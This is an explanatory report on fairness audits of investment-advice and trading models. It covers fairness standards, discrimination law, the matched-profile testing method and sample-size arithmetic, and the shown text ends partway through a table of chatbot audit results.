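# Fairness audits and misuse risks of predictive models used in financial trading and advice

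## Which models are used in trading and advice, and how they can harm people

A predictive model is any system that turns data into a forecast, a score or a recommendation. This includes both a fixed spreadsheet formula and a large language model such as the one behind ChatGPT. Banks, brokers and fund managers use these models at almost every step between a saver's bank account and the stock exchange. Some models choose a portfolio or decide what an investing app displays, while others price clients' orders or trade for the firm itself. Savers also take money questions to models that aren't run by financial firms.

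A fairness audit tests whether a model treats some clients worse than others without good reason. This test alone misses other harms. A model can treat every client identically and still cost them all money to benefit the firm that runs it, and a trading model can distort prices for people who are not clients of any firm.

### One client and four models

Suppose that Ana, who is thirty, has $20,000 in savings and has never invested.

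Ana starts with a robo-adviser, a regulated service that automatically builds a portfolio from a client's answers to a questionnaire. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) lists what these questionnaires collect, which is the client's goals, tolerance for loss and number of years until they need the money. The service uses Ana's answers to work out a risk profile, a score for how much loss she can bear financially and how much she is willing to bear. Not all providers measure both. Morningstar (2025), a fund-research firm that reviewed 16 American robo-advisers, found that Wealthfront's questionnaire covers both, while E-Trade's short one leaves out what the client can afford to lose. It also found no agreement on what to ask or how many questions to ask, with some services asking only a handful and others more than a dozen. So two honest robo-advisers may well give Ana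 different risk profiles.

The service uses her risk profile to choose from a set of ready-made portfolios ranked by risk. E-Trade offers six, Fidelity Go eight and Wealthfront twenty. Each portfolio is mostly a split between stocks and bonds, which the service buys through low-cost index funds. Services usually calculate the split using modern portfolio theory, a method from the 1950s for getting the highest expected return at a given level of risk. Suppose Ana's portfolio is 60% stocks and 40% bonds, or $12,000 and $8,000. If stocks then gain 25% while bonds stay flat, she holds $15,000 in stocks and $8,000 in bonds, and stocks make up about 65% of the total. Most services rebalance once a major holding drifts from its target by a set amount, such as 5 percentage points in Morningstar's example. Here the service would restore the 60/40 split by selling $1,200 of her stock funds and buying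 bonds. The median service in the review charges 0.25% a year, or $50 on her original $20,000, compared with $200 for a traditional adviser charging 1%.

A firm that runs a robo-adviser under its own name may not have built it. UBS and Wells Fargo both use a portfolio algorithm from another company, SigFig. A fault in that algorithm could affect clients of both banks, and an auditor who asks either bank for the code may find that the bank does not have it.

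Before she accepts the portfolio, Ana asks ChatGPT whether 60/40 is sensible. She is using it as a chatbot adviser, a general-purpose language model that people ask for financial advice. It has no set questionnaire. It responds in text to whatever she types, and she has to act on the answer herself. Its developer, an AI company, has no duty to know her finances before it answers. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of people to write such prompts, then simulated whole working lives and retirements spent following the answers. The advice was mostly sensible, recommending larger savings buffers, diversified stock funds and fewer stocks with age. It also raised topics people had not thought to ask about. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the study, *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026), 83% of the answers mentioned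 liquidity (how quickly one can get at the money), although only 6% of the people had.

But with income and market returns held equal, prompts from people with little financial knowledge led to answers that produced nearly $50,000 less simulated wealth at age 60 than prompts from knowledgeable people, a gap of about 4%.

A broker's app may also use a model to decide which stocks and offers a client sees and when to send her notifications, based on what she and similar users have tapped, held and traded. These rankings and prompts aren't labelled as advice, but they may influence how she invests more than a robo-adviser does. Feng and colleagues criticise Robinhood, an American broker, for its game-like interface. They also criticise eToro, which lets clients automatically copy another client's trades, for the opaque way it ranks the traders available to copy. Prompts can also work in the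 client's favour, as when Fidelity Go sends text alerts encouraging people to stay invested for the long term. The effect depends largely on what the firm chose to maximise, which clients cannot see in the app.

When Ana taps "buy", trading models handle her order. Her broker may pass it to a dealer, a firm that buys and sells from its own stock of shares, and the dealer may pay the broker for this stream of client orders, called order flow. The dealer's models use recent trades and the orders waiting in the market to forecast where the price will go in the next moments. They also sort incoming orders. A dealer loses money when it trades with someone who knows the price is about to move, and a beginner's $500 purchase carries much less of that risk than a hedge fund's order, so the dealer can afford to give the two different prices. Finally, the models set the dealer's quotes and place its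 own orders in the market. Banks, funds and specialist trading firms run similar systems for themselves.

More of this work is moving to trading agents, AI systems that decide on and place trades within limits a person has set. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents*, a January 2026 notice from the body that oversees American brokers, lists "trade execution agents" among the kinds the industry is beginning to explore, with varying degrees of human oversight. Ana may soon have one. Robinhood counted agentic trading among 17 new products on its third-quarter earnings call, according to 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese news report.

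### What can go wrong

When people call a model biased, they usually mean that it treats people unequally. Choukhmane and colleagues gave a model prompts that were identical except for the sentence "I am a man" or "I am a woman", and it recommended less stock to the women. Holding less stock usually leads to less wealth after forty years, and when men and women wrote prompts in their own words, the advice women received led to nearly $60,000 less. The researchers estimate that about two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock arose because men and women write different prompts, and one-third came from the gender label itself. Whether either part is unfair depends on how one defines fairness, and the researchers acknowledge that the model may be making a reasonable guess about what women prefer.

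A second harm occurs when a firm profits at its client's expense, usually because of a conflict of interest, in which the firm gains from a recommendation that is worse for the client. Cash holdings are the clearest example. Robo-advisers typically keep up to 3% of a portfolio in cash, which would be up to $600 of Ana's $20,000. Morningstar found that Schwab Intelligent Portfolios held 13% on average, or $2,600 for Ana, and it lists steering clients' assets into in-house cash accounts among the ways a provider can earn money beyond its stated fee. The cash did soften losses in 2022, and by late 2024 Schwab had tied the interest on it to a money-market fund yielding 4.32%, but over most long periods cash lowers returns. Feng and colleagues describe conflicts that are harder to spot, such as a preference for the firm's own funds, payments for routing orders, and sign-up questions whose real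 purpose is to sell a premium service. A test that compares men with women would not detect these harms, because they affect both alike.

When these products damage the market, they also harm people who don't use them. If 10,000 eToro users copy the same trader and that trader sells, all their accounts sell within moments, and the price drops much further than one person's sale could have pushed it. Anyone else selling that afternoon gets less, including a pension fund with no connection to the trader. Feng and colleagues list this kind of fragility among the risks of copy-trading.

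Nobody in that example meant any harm, and the same is probably true of the stock advice to women, which may reflect patterns in the model's training data. The standard example of deliberate misuse is spoofing, in which a trader tries to mislead others by placing orders he intends to cancel. Suppose he uses a model to post large buy orders just as Ana wants to buy. The price rises, he sells to her at the higher price, and he cancels the orders. A private client, as well as a financial firm, could set up a trading agent to do this.

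Many real cases probably fall between accidental and deliberate harm. For example, a broker might train a model to send customers prompts that produce as many trades as possible. Nobody there asked for customers to lose money, but the broker chose that target knowing that it earns more when they trade more. A test that measures outcomes will detect the losses whatever the motive. Motive matters when someone has to decide whether the firm made a mistake or committed an offence. Spoofing in particular depends on what the trader intended. The proof of intent is usually in emails, design documents and old versions of the code, which few auditors see.

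### Who can audit a model, and what they can see

An audit is a structured check of a system against a stated standard, with evidence that others can re-examine. The firm's own staff have the most access, since they can read the code, retrieve every client's answers and portfolio, and run invented clients through the model as often as they like, but they report to the people who profit from it. A hired auditor sees only what the contract allows and is paid by the firm being audited. A financial regulator can demand records from the firms it supervises and compare one firm with another, but it may have no authority over the developer of a general-purpose chatbot. Outside researchers have only public filings and what they can learn by using the product as customers.

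Morningstar's review of 16 robo-advisers shows how little information an outside reviewer may have. Seven of them declined its survey and gave no interviews, so Morningstar rated them on public information alone. Citi, Empower and E-Trade disclosed too little for it to work out which kinds of asset their portfolios held. Morningstar also had ties to some of the companies in this market. It left out Ellevest because it had owned a stake in the company, but it rated E-Trade, which licenses a risk questionnaire from Morningstar, and disclosed the link. Such ties are common enough in finance that readers of any audit should look for them.

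Chatbots are easier for outsiders to test than robo-advisers because anyone can send them thousands of prompts. Choukhmane and colleagues used this access to isolate the effect of a single sentence about gender, but they could not determine why it had that effect from prompts alone. Trading models are the hardest to test because outsiders cannot query them and can only study the resulting trades.

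### How many people use them

Robo-advisers are well established but manage less money than their early promoters expected. Morningstar estimates that Americans had $634 billion to $754 billion in digital advice in 2024, about 2% of the $36.8 trillion held by households with between $100,000 and $5 million. ThinkAdvisor's *10 Best Robo-Advisors* (2024) cites a higher estimate of over $1 trillion in late 2023 from Condor Capital, a wealth manager that tracks the industry. Morningstar based its range partly on Condor's statistics, so the estimates most likely differ because they include different services.

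Individual firms have kept growing. Wealthfront (2026) reported $96.6 billion on its platform at the end of April 2026. Sanders (2026), in *Wealthfront Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*, gives $99 billion for the following quarter and reports that the total passed $100 billion in August. These totals include clients' cash accounts, so not all of the money is in robo-advice.

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots for financial advice vary widely. MIT Sloan states that more than half of American and British adults have asked AI for financial advice. That is hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), a February survey in which only about half of American adults used chatbots for anything. El Issa, in *Data*, reports 26% of Americans from a survey by NerdWallet, a personal-finance site. The lowest figure, from the polling firm Gallup, is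 also the most carefully defined. Kemp, in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, reports that three-quarters of American adults had sought financial guidance in the past year and that 18% of those had used AI tools, or 13 to 14% of all adults. Morga (2026), in *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, covers the same survey, but the headline omits that the figure applies only to people who sought guidance.

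Gallup's breakdown by age and financial stress is more useful to an auditor than the total. About one in four American adults under about 45 had used AI for financial guidance, against 7% of baby boomers. Among people who had sought guidance, 21% of those under financial stress had turned to AI, compared with 15% of those who were comfortable. Only 14% of the stressed group had turned to a professional adviser, compared with 60% of the comfortable group. Few people who ask chatbots about money are therefore likely to have a professional who could catch a bad answer. Only 3% of American adults have a great deal of confidence in AI's financial expertise.

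## What counts as fair treatment in investment advice

Auditors can use several reasonable standards to judge whether a gap in advice between two groups is unfair. The same model can pass some and fail others, so an auditor should choose a standard before seeing any results. An auditor who chooses afterwards can nearly always find one that the model meets.

### Five standards

Suppose a robo-adviser offers only two portfolios, a cautious one and an aggressive one made up mostly of stocks. Its clients belong to two groups, A and B, such as men and women. R = 1 means the model recommends the aggressive portfolio to a client, and R = 0 means it recommends the cautious one. T = 1 means the client truly has high risk tolerance, and T = 0 means they don't. G is the client's group. P(R = 1 | G = A), where the vertical bar means "among", is the share of group A that gets the aggressive recommendation.

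The simplest standard is the same advice for identical finances. If x stands for one full set of answers about money, goals and attitude to loss, then for every x

R(x, A) = R(x, B)

Advice is fair in this sense if changing only a client's group never changes the portfolio. A matched-profile test checks this by giving a model clients who are identical except for one trait, so the auditor doesn't need to know what any client truly wants. But if the auditor counts a postcode or first name among the client's answers (x), a model can pass the test while using that information to infer the client's ethnicity.

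Equal recommendation rates leaves finances out altogether:

P(R = 1 | G = A) = P(R = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity means that the same share of each group gets the aggressive portfolio. An auditor can compute this from the recommendations alone, so it makes a good first check. Requiring it, though, would move clients out of portfolios that suit them whenever the groups' investment needs really differ.

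Equal error rates compares only clients who want the same thing:

P(R = 1 | T = 1, G = A) = P(R = 1 | T = 1, G = B)

P(R = 1 | T = 0, G = A) = P(R = 1 | T = 0, G = B)

Risk-tolerant clients have the same chance of getting the aggressive portfolio in either group, and risk-averse clients have the same chance of getting it by mistake. A risk-tolerant client wrongly given the cautious portfolio gives up decades of growth, while a risk-averse client wrongly given the aggressive one may panic and sell in a crash.

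Equal meaning of a risk profile starts from the model's score, S. For every score s

P(T = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(T = 1 | S = s, G = B)

A profile of "high" should be right equally often for men and for women. If it is less reliable for women, a human adviser has a reason to discount a woman's score but not a man's, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

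Equal long-run results is about money. With W for wealth at retirement, m for the money a client starts with, and E for an average,

E[W | m, G = A] = E[W | m, G = B]

By one standard, advice is fair if clients who start out equally rich end up, on average, equally rich. Choukhmane and colleagues simulated wealth gaps of this kind. An auditor who did not compare clients with equal starting wealth would blame the model for pay gaps it did not cause. Even with that comparison, the standard counts only wealth, and some people would gladly accept less wealth in return for smaller losses.

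### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 clients, and each client has $20,000. In group A, 50 clients truly have high risk tolerance, and in group B, 30 do. The model uses clients' answers but not their group, and it recommends the aggressive portfolio to 90% of high-tolerance clients and 10% of low-tolerance clients.

In A, that means 45 of the 50 tolerant clients and 5 of the other 50, so 45 of the 50 aggressive recommendations (90%) are right. In B, it means 27 of the 30 tolerant clients and 7 of the other 70, so 27 of 34 recommendations (79%) are right. Suppose the aggressive portfolio earns 6% a year for thirty years and the cautious one earns 4%. Each client's $20,000 then becomes about $114,900 in the aggressive portfolio or $64,900 in the cautious one.

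| Standard | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same advice for identical finances | same rule | same rule | Yes |
| Equal recommendation rates | 50% | 34% | No |
| Equal error rates | 90% and 10% | 90% and 10% | Yes |
| Equal meaning of a "high" profile | right for 90% | right for 79% | No |
| Equal long-run results (average wealth) | $89,900 | $81,900 | No |

Among clients this model assigns to the aggressive portfolio, those in group B are about twice as likely as those in group A to be unsuited to it. Nobody programmed the model to treat the groups differently, and it recognises risk-tolerant clients equally well in both.

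### Why no model can meet every standard

Even a model that never made a mistake would not solve this. It would recommend the aggressive portfolio to 50 clients in A and 30 in B. Error rates would be zero in both groups, and "high" would mean the same thing in each, but the gap in recommendation rates would grow from 16 points to 20, and the gap in average wealth from $8,000 to $10,000. To equalise the rates at 50%, the service would have to put 20 clients from B into a portfolio they cannot tolerate. Whenever true tolerance differs between the groups, correct advice produces unequal recommendation rates.

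The conflict between equal error rates and equal meaning is less obvious. Let p be the share of a group with high tolerance, t the share of those clients who get the aggressive portfolio, and f the share of low-tolerance clients who get it by mistake. Among everyone who gets it, the ratio of right to wrong recommendations is

[p / (1 − p)] × [t / f]

With equal error rates, t and f are the same in both groups. Here they are 0.9 and 0.1, so t / f is 9. But p / (1 − p) is 1 in group A and 3/7 in group B, so the ratio is 9 to 1 in A and only about 3.9 to 1 in B. When both groups share the same t and f, the ratios can match only if the groups also have the same p or the model never gives the aggressive portfolio by mistake.

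The service could try to fix B's ratio by requiring stronger answers from B clients before profiling them as tolerant. That would misclassify more of B's truly tolerant clients, so the groups' error rates would no longer be equal. It would also give two people with identical answers different portfolios because of their group.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a general version for scores with any number of levels. Suppose the score is the estimated probability that a client is tolerant, and that it is accurate on average within each group. Let y be the average score of tolerant clients and z the average score of the others. Since a group's average score must then equal its share of tolerant clients,

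(1 − p)z + py = p

If two groups have different values of p but the same y and z, then z must be 0 and y must be 1, which is perfect prediction. Any realistic model must in that case violate at least one of the conditions. For example, if low-tolerance clients have an average score of 0.2 in both groups, tolerant clients average 0.80 in A but only 0.53 in B. Even a model that nearly meets all the conditions must either predict almost perfectly or have groups with almost equal values of p. The theorem also applies to human advisers because it does not depend on how the scores are produced.

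The paper addressed a dispute about COMPAS, software that estimates whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again. Critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher-risk more often than white defendants. Its defenders answered that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. The theorem explains how both claims were true.

Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend a standard. For investment advice, a sensible minimum is to give clients with identical finances the same advice. This standard is the easiest to test, and breaking it is the closest to what discrimination law usually forbids. Equal error rates should probably come next, since the wrong portfolio harms a client whatever the average for her group. But testing error rates requires knowing each client's true risk tolerance, which nobody observes directly. Eyting, Hett and Laudenbach (2025)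 registered a plan for a German trial, *Unintended discrimination in financial advice*, that offers one way around this problem. Clients would fill in a standard adviser's questionnaire and also use an interactive simulation to choose how much of a portfolio to put at risk. About 2,000 laypeople and 400 professional advisers would then recommend portfolios, and the researchers would check whether the advice matched the simulated choices equally well for men and women. The simulated choice is only one measurement of what a person wants, though it is closer to a real decision than a questionnaire answer.

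### Which facts about a client may count

Every test that compares clients with identical finances needs a list of the facts that may change a portfolio. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia that audits three chatbots, sorts client attributes into three classes.

The financial attributes are stated risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income. Few people dispute their relevance. The life-cycle attributes are age, marital status, dependants and type of employment. These may matter because they relate to how long the client will live, how many people the money must support and how steady the client's income is. The protected attributes are sex and ethnicity. In the audit's scheme, these should not change a recommendation once the financial facts are known, even if they correlate with risk tolerance in the population.

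Most disputes concern the life-cycle class. Much of what a client's age indicates is their time horizon, so age adds less once a service has asked about the horizon. All three chatbots nevertheless gave older clients more cautious advice than younger ones with the same stated horizon, income and tolerance. One can object that this counts the same fact twice, or defend it because a 62-year-old has fewer working years in which to earn back a loss, even if she won't touch the money for thirty years. The defence works for someone who lives on a salary but mostly fails for someone with a secure pension, so a service would do better to ask how long the client expects to keep earning.

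Marital status is harder to defend. The relevant fact is who depends on the client's money, and a single mother may support more people than a married man without children. Similarly, a freelancer's income may be less steady, but a freelancer with two years' expenses in the bank can take more risk than one with a month's. The service could collect information about dependents and savings instead of using marital status and employment as proxies for them.

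Removing sex and ethnicity from a model's inputs does not guarantee fair treatment, because other data can reveal them. The Bond audit cites research by Bowen and colleagues in which chatbots recommended worse mortgage terms for Black applicants even when only proxies such as geography indicated race.

### May a model infer risk tolerance from sex?

Few people defend using ethnicity as an input to investment advice. More people defend using sex, because surveys often find that women report lower risk tolerance than men on average. A chatbot that gets a one-line question has to assume something about the person who sent it. If men and women do differ, its guess about risk tolerance will be more accurate on average if it uses sex. A model that ignores sex falls back on an average over everyone, and more women may end up in portfolios riskier than they would have chosen.

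The obvious objection is that an average describes few of the people in it. In the worked example, 30% of group B have high risk tolerance, and a model that guessed from the group alone would get every one of them wrong. The guess is also useful only when the service has asked bad questions. If 90% of tolerant clients and 10% of the others answer "high" to a good question, a client who answers "high" has a 90% chance of being tolerant if she is in A and a 79% chance if she is in B. The aggressive portfolio is the better bet either way, so knowing her group changes nothing. If the question is poor, and 60% of tolerant clients and 40% of the others answer "high", the chances are 60% in A and 39% in B, and a model that used the group would go against the B client's own answer.

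Eyting, Hett and colleagues report in *Unintended Discrimination in Financial Advice* that human advisers rely too much on stereotypes and too little on individual clients' preferences, which leads to less suitable recommendations. Assessing each client individually substantially reduces the problem.

Firms can also use an accurate inference against the client. Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Differences in Financial Advice*, studied 27,000 meetings at a large German bank and found that advisers gave women more self-serving advice. Their surveys suggest that advisers treated sex as a sign of how much a client knew about finance. For *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, researchers sent undercover clients to all 65 local advisory firms in Hong Kong. Advisers at the financial planning firms were especially likely to tell women who seemed confident and highly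 risk tolerant to buy only individual or only local securities, which is poor diversification.

Models adjust their advice for women in different directions. The model in Choukhmane and colleagues' study recommended less stock for women, while Claude recommended slightly more risk for them in the Bond audit. A service that can ask a client a question has little excuse for guessing the answer from her sex. Guessing is easier to justify when a chatbot must answer at once, but even then it could state its assumption and invite a correction.

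### Which discrimination laws reach investment advice

Discrimination law generally distinguishes two kinds of unequal treatment. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, which roughly corresponds to the standard that clients with identical finances should get the same advice. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, means applying a rule to everyone that puts a group at a disadvantage without a good enough justification. Such a claim usually starts from something like unequal recommendation rates. In the worked example, the firm would justify its rates of 50% and 34% by pointing to the clients' risk tolerance.

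| | Credit | Insurance | Investment advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Federal law covers race, sex, age, marital status and other traits | Mainly state law | No general federal ban; state laws vary |
| EU | Sex and race | Sex and race; no sex-based prices in new contracts | Sex and race |
| UK | Most protected traits, but firms may use age | Firms may use age and disability with relevant data, but not sex | Most protected traits, but firms may use age |

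EU law on sex discrimination applies to anyone who offers services to the public, which appears to include robo-advisers. *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) bans both direct and indirect discrimination, and defines direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably than another person "in a comparable situation". A firm that used sex as an input might argue that men and women are not in comparable situations because their average risk tolerance differs, or that a cautious portfolio is not less favourable.

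Insurers lost a similar statistical justification for charging men and women different premiums. FRA's *CJEU* (2011), a case summary from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, describes a challenge to a Belgian provision that allowed this if accurate data supported it. The Court of Justice struck down the exemption behind the provision from December 21, 2012. The ruling does not decide the matter for investment advice, but it makes it risky to defend unequal treatment by arguing that group averages really do differ.

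Age has much less protection in the EU. Outside the workplace, EU law covers discrimination based on sex and race but not religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025). The Commission proposed a law to fill that gap in 2008. According to EPR's *Danish Presidency of the Council of the EU fails to draft*, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, then decided that October to keep it, but the member states have never reached the unanimous vote needed to pass it. National laws may go further.

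In the UK, the *Equality Act 2010* bans discrimination in services, with some exceptions. The age exception covers services "of a banking, credit, insurance, personal pension, investment or payment nature". A firm that uses age to assess risk must rely on relevant information from a reasonable source. The UK Government's guide for firms, *Equality Act 2010 and age discrimination* (2012), lists investment advice among the services covered and accepts a firm's own data as a source. It requires no particular paperwork, but a firm that cannot show its evidence cannot use the exception. A risk profile that includes age is arguably an assessment of risk, so an auditor should ask to see the data behind the age rule. The Act's exception for sex applied to insurance and ended in December 2012. The ban on discrimination in services does not cover marriage and civil partnership, as Garden Court Chambers'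 *Services and Public Functions under the Equality Act 2010* (2010) notes.

American federal law has a much larger gap. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Getting Uncle Sam to Enforce Your Civil Rights* describes the two main financial statutes, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act, which concern loans and housing. Courts have read the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers places such as hotels and restaurants, as not covering financial institutions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Senate Banking Committee Members Propose Fair Access to Financial Services Act* (2020), a law firm's note. State laws typically cover these institutions, though some states have weak laws or none. The bill discussed in the note would have covered brokers and investment advisers, but it did not become law.

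The Senate Banking Committee's *The Fair Access to Financial Services Act* presents its sponsors' argument that current law permits discrimination by banks. This is slightly overstated, because an 1866 statute bars intentional race discrimination in making contracts, though it does not cover sex. Advisers also owe their clients duties under securities law, but these mostly concern whether advice suits the client, not whether someone else would have received the same advice.

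The US rules on unintended discrimination that changed in 2026 were about lending. Since 1977, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had included an "effects test" under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in a final rule on April 22. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*, the agency reasoned that the Act's text, unlike that of the Fair Housing Act, does not allow effects-based ("disparate impact") claims. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the consumer-law group NCLC, counters that Congress, the courts and regulators had accepted such claims for 50 years. It also ties the change to an April 2025 presidential order that told agencies to drop disparate impact generally. The Federal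 Trade Commission has stopped enforcing such claims too (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm blog, fair-housing groups had sued in May but did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, where a majority may well side with the CFPB. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

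Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) lists credit cards, car loans and personal loans among the products most affected by the new rule, since mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. State laws have not changed. The rule changes almost nothing for a robo-adviser, because Regulation B never covered the choice of a portfolio. It does affect a broker whose app also lends clients money to buy shares, because using a model to approve or refuse those loans is a credit decision.

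## Testing an advice model with matched client profiles

An outsider can run a matched-profile test because it needs only invented clients. Long before chatbots existed, economists ran similar tests on employers by mailing them matching job applications under different names.

If a robo-adviser applies a fixed formula, a few pairs may be enough to test it. The same answers always lead to the same portfolio, so when two matched clients get different portfolios, the formula must be using the trait. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor needs enough pairs to separate the effect of the trait from this random variation.

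### The procedure

1. Choose the attributes. One is the trait under test, such as sex. The others are facts that may properly change a portfolio, such as risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income. The auditor must also decide how the prompt reveals the trait. The word "woman" is unmistakable. A first name is closer to real use, but it is a weaker cue and can hint at age or class as well, so each group needs several names. An occupation carries financial information of its own. Etgar, Oestreicher-Singer and Yahav, in *Implicit bias in LLMs*, signalled sex only through the client's profession and found that GPT-4 gave less risky advice to the implied women, but part of such a gap may come from what a job suggests about pay and security.

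2. Build the profiles. The attributes usually combine into far more clients than anyone needs, so the auditor draws a random sample and gives each client a twin who differs only in the trait under test. Many of the clients should sit near the border between two portfolios. A very cautious client who needs the money in five years will get the cautious portfolio whatever her name is.

3. Fix the wording. Everything except the trait stays the same to the letter, including the order of the facts. Small changes of phrasing can move a model's answer, so the auditor should run the test again with a second wording to see whether the result survives.

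4. Repeat each query, perhaps five times, in a new conversation each time. This measures how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. A chatbot app that remembers earlier chats could carry the first twin's portfolio over to the second, so the auditor has to switch its memory off.

5. Record the exact model version, the date and the settings. Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer, matters most, though some companies don't let users change it. The record should also state whether the queries went through the consumer app or the API (the direct connection that programmers use), because the app may add instructions that the user never sees.

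6. Convert the answers to numbers. This is easy if the model picks from a list. If it answers freely, the auditor needs rules written in advance, for example that "60 to 70% in stocks" counts as 65%. Whoever applies the rules should not know which twin got which answer. Refusals are results too, since a model could refuse one group more often than another.

7. Estimate the gap. For each pair, subtract one twin's average equity share (the percentage in stocks) from the other's, then average over all the pairs. A 95% confidence interval around that average gives the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well.

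8. Correct for multiple tests. A test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm one time in twenty when there is nothing to find. An auditor who runs twenty independent tests on a perfectly fair model therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Holm's method deals with this by ranking the p-values. A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model ignored the trait. The smallest must be below 5% divided by the number of tests, the next below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails.

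9. Report the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference that an audit of this size would probably find. A report of "no gap" means little without it.

### How many pairs a test needs

An auditor is probably looking for a small gap. For *The Worth of a “Wo”*, Foltyn and Olsson (2026) sent 33 widely used language models from five companies prompts that were identical except for one word, "man" or "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less into stock funds than men. The gap persisted across companies, model generations and levels of model complexity.

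Suppose an auditor wants to be able to find a gap of that size. Call the true gap δ. Let σ be the standard deviation of the paired differences, which measures how widely the gap varies from one pair of twins to the next. Averaging over n pairs shrinks the noise in the result to σ / √n, known as the standard error. To pass a test at the 5% level, the measured gap must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But the measured gap will sometimes fall short of the true one. For the test to succeed 80% of the time (80% power), the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.80 in all:

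δ = 2.80 × σ / √n, and therefore n = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

If σ is 10 points, finding a gap of 1.8 points takes (28 / 1.8)², or about 242 pairs. That is 484 queries if the model answers each prompt once.

Solving the formula for δ gives the minimum detectable effect, which is 2.8 points with 100 pairs and 0.9 points with 1,000. Halving this effect takes four times as many pairs. The standard deviation of 10 points is an assumption, and an auditor should replace it with a figure from a small pilot.

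An auditor usually learns more per query by testing new client pairs than by repeating prompts. Suppose σ² is 100 squared points, of which 64 come from random variation between answers to the same prompt and 36 from real differences between pairs. Averaging five answers per prompt cuts the 64 to about 13, so σ falls to 7 and the auditor needs only 118 pairs. But those pairs take 1,180 queries, while 242 pairs asked once take 484. Some repeats are still necessary to estimate how much of σ² comes from randomness.

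A gap of 1.8 points costs a client very little in any one year. If stocks return 4 percentage points a year more than bonds, a difference called the equity premium, the woman's portfolio grows more slowly by 0.018 × 4%, or 0.072% a year. That is less than a third of the 0.25% that the median American robo-adviser charges. Over 40 years the loss compounds:

1 − (1 − 0.00072)⁴⁰ ≈ 2.8%

If a lump sum would otherwise have grown to $200,000, she ends up with about $5,700 less. Someone who saves a little every month loses a smaller share, because later deposits are invested for fewer years. The calculation also doesn't include the benefit of her slightly smaller losses in bad years.

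### The Bond University audit

*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*, the June 2026 audit from Bond University, followed most of these steps and gives enough detail for readers to check the statistics. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT 5.5 (ChatGPT below), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. They described each client by nine attributes and drew 1,000 of the 17,496 possible combinations. They used eight names to signal sex and ethnicity, including Michael and Sarah Anderson and Jamal and Keisha Washington.

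Every client had $200,000 to invest and a choice of Portfolio A (30% stocks), B (60%) or C (90%). The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return, volatility and largest past loss, and instructed the model not to refuse or refer the client elsewhere for advice. Each model received each client's profile five times, once on May 8 and four times on May 28, at the companies' default settings.

Risk tolerance and time horizon determined most of the answers. The models were also fairly consistent. ChatGPT gave the same answer all five times for 89% of the clients, Gemini for 91.5% and Claude for 83%, and no model switched between A and C for the same client.

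ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all made the same recommendation for only 73% of the clients. Claude gave the cautious portfolio to 28% of clients, compared with 49% for ChatGPT. For a single, salaried 45-year-old White man earning $300,000, with moderate risk tolerance and 30 years until retirement, the researchers estimated a 4% chance of getting the aggressive portfolio from ChatGPT, 17% from Claude and 37% from Gemini. Changing his sex or ethnicity shifted each estimate by at most 10 percentage points.

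The researchers fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates how much each attribute shifts the odds of a riskier portfolio when the other attributes stay the same. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio is the factor by which an attribute multiplies the odds, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. For the man above, Claude's 17.1% chance equals odds of 0.206. Claude's odds ratio for women is 1.44, so the odds for an otherwise identical woman are 0.297, a chance of 22.9%. The same ratio would raise a 1% chance only to 1.4%.

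| Odds ratio for a riskier portfolio | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, compared with a man | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.44* |
| Black, compared with White | 0.90 | 0.69* | 1.09 |
| Hispanic/Latino, compared with White | 0.72 | 0.63* | 0.95 |
| Asian, compared with White | 0.80 | 0.67* | 1.01 |
| Aged 62, compared with 28 | 0.21* | 0.43* | 0.16* |
| Married with dependants, compared with single | 0.40* | 0.43* | 0.53* |
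| Gig worker, compared with salaried | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.64* |
| Saving for education, compared with retirement | 0.31* | 0.18* | 2.95* |
| Minimum detectable effect for sex | 1.51 | about 1.4 | 1.30 |
| Minimum detectable effect for ethnicity | 1.77 | 1.59 | 1.45 |

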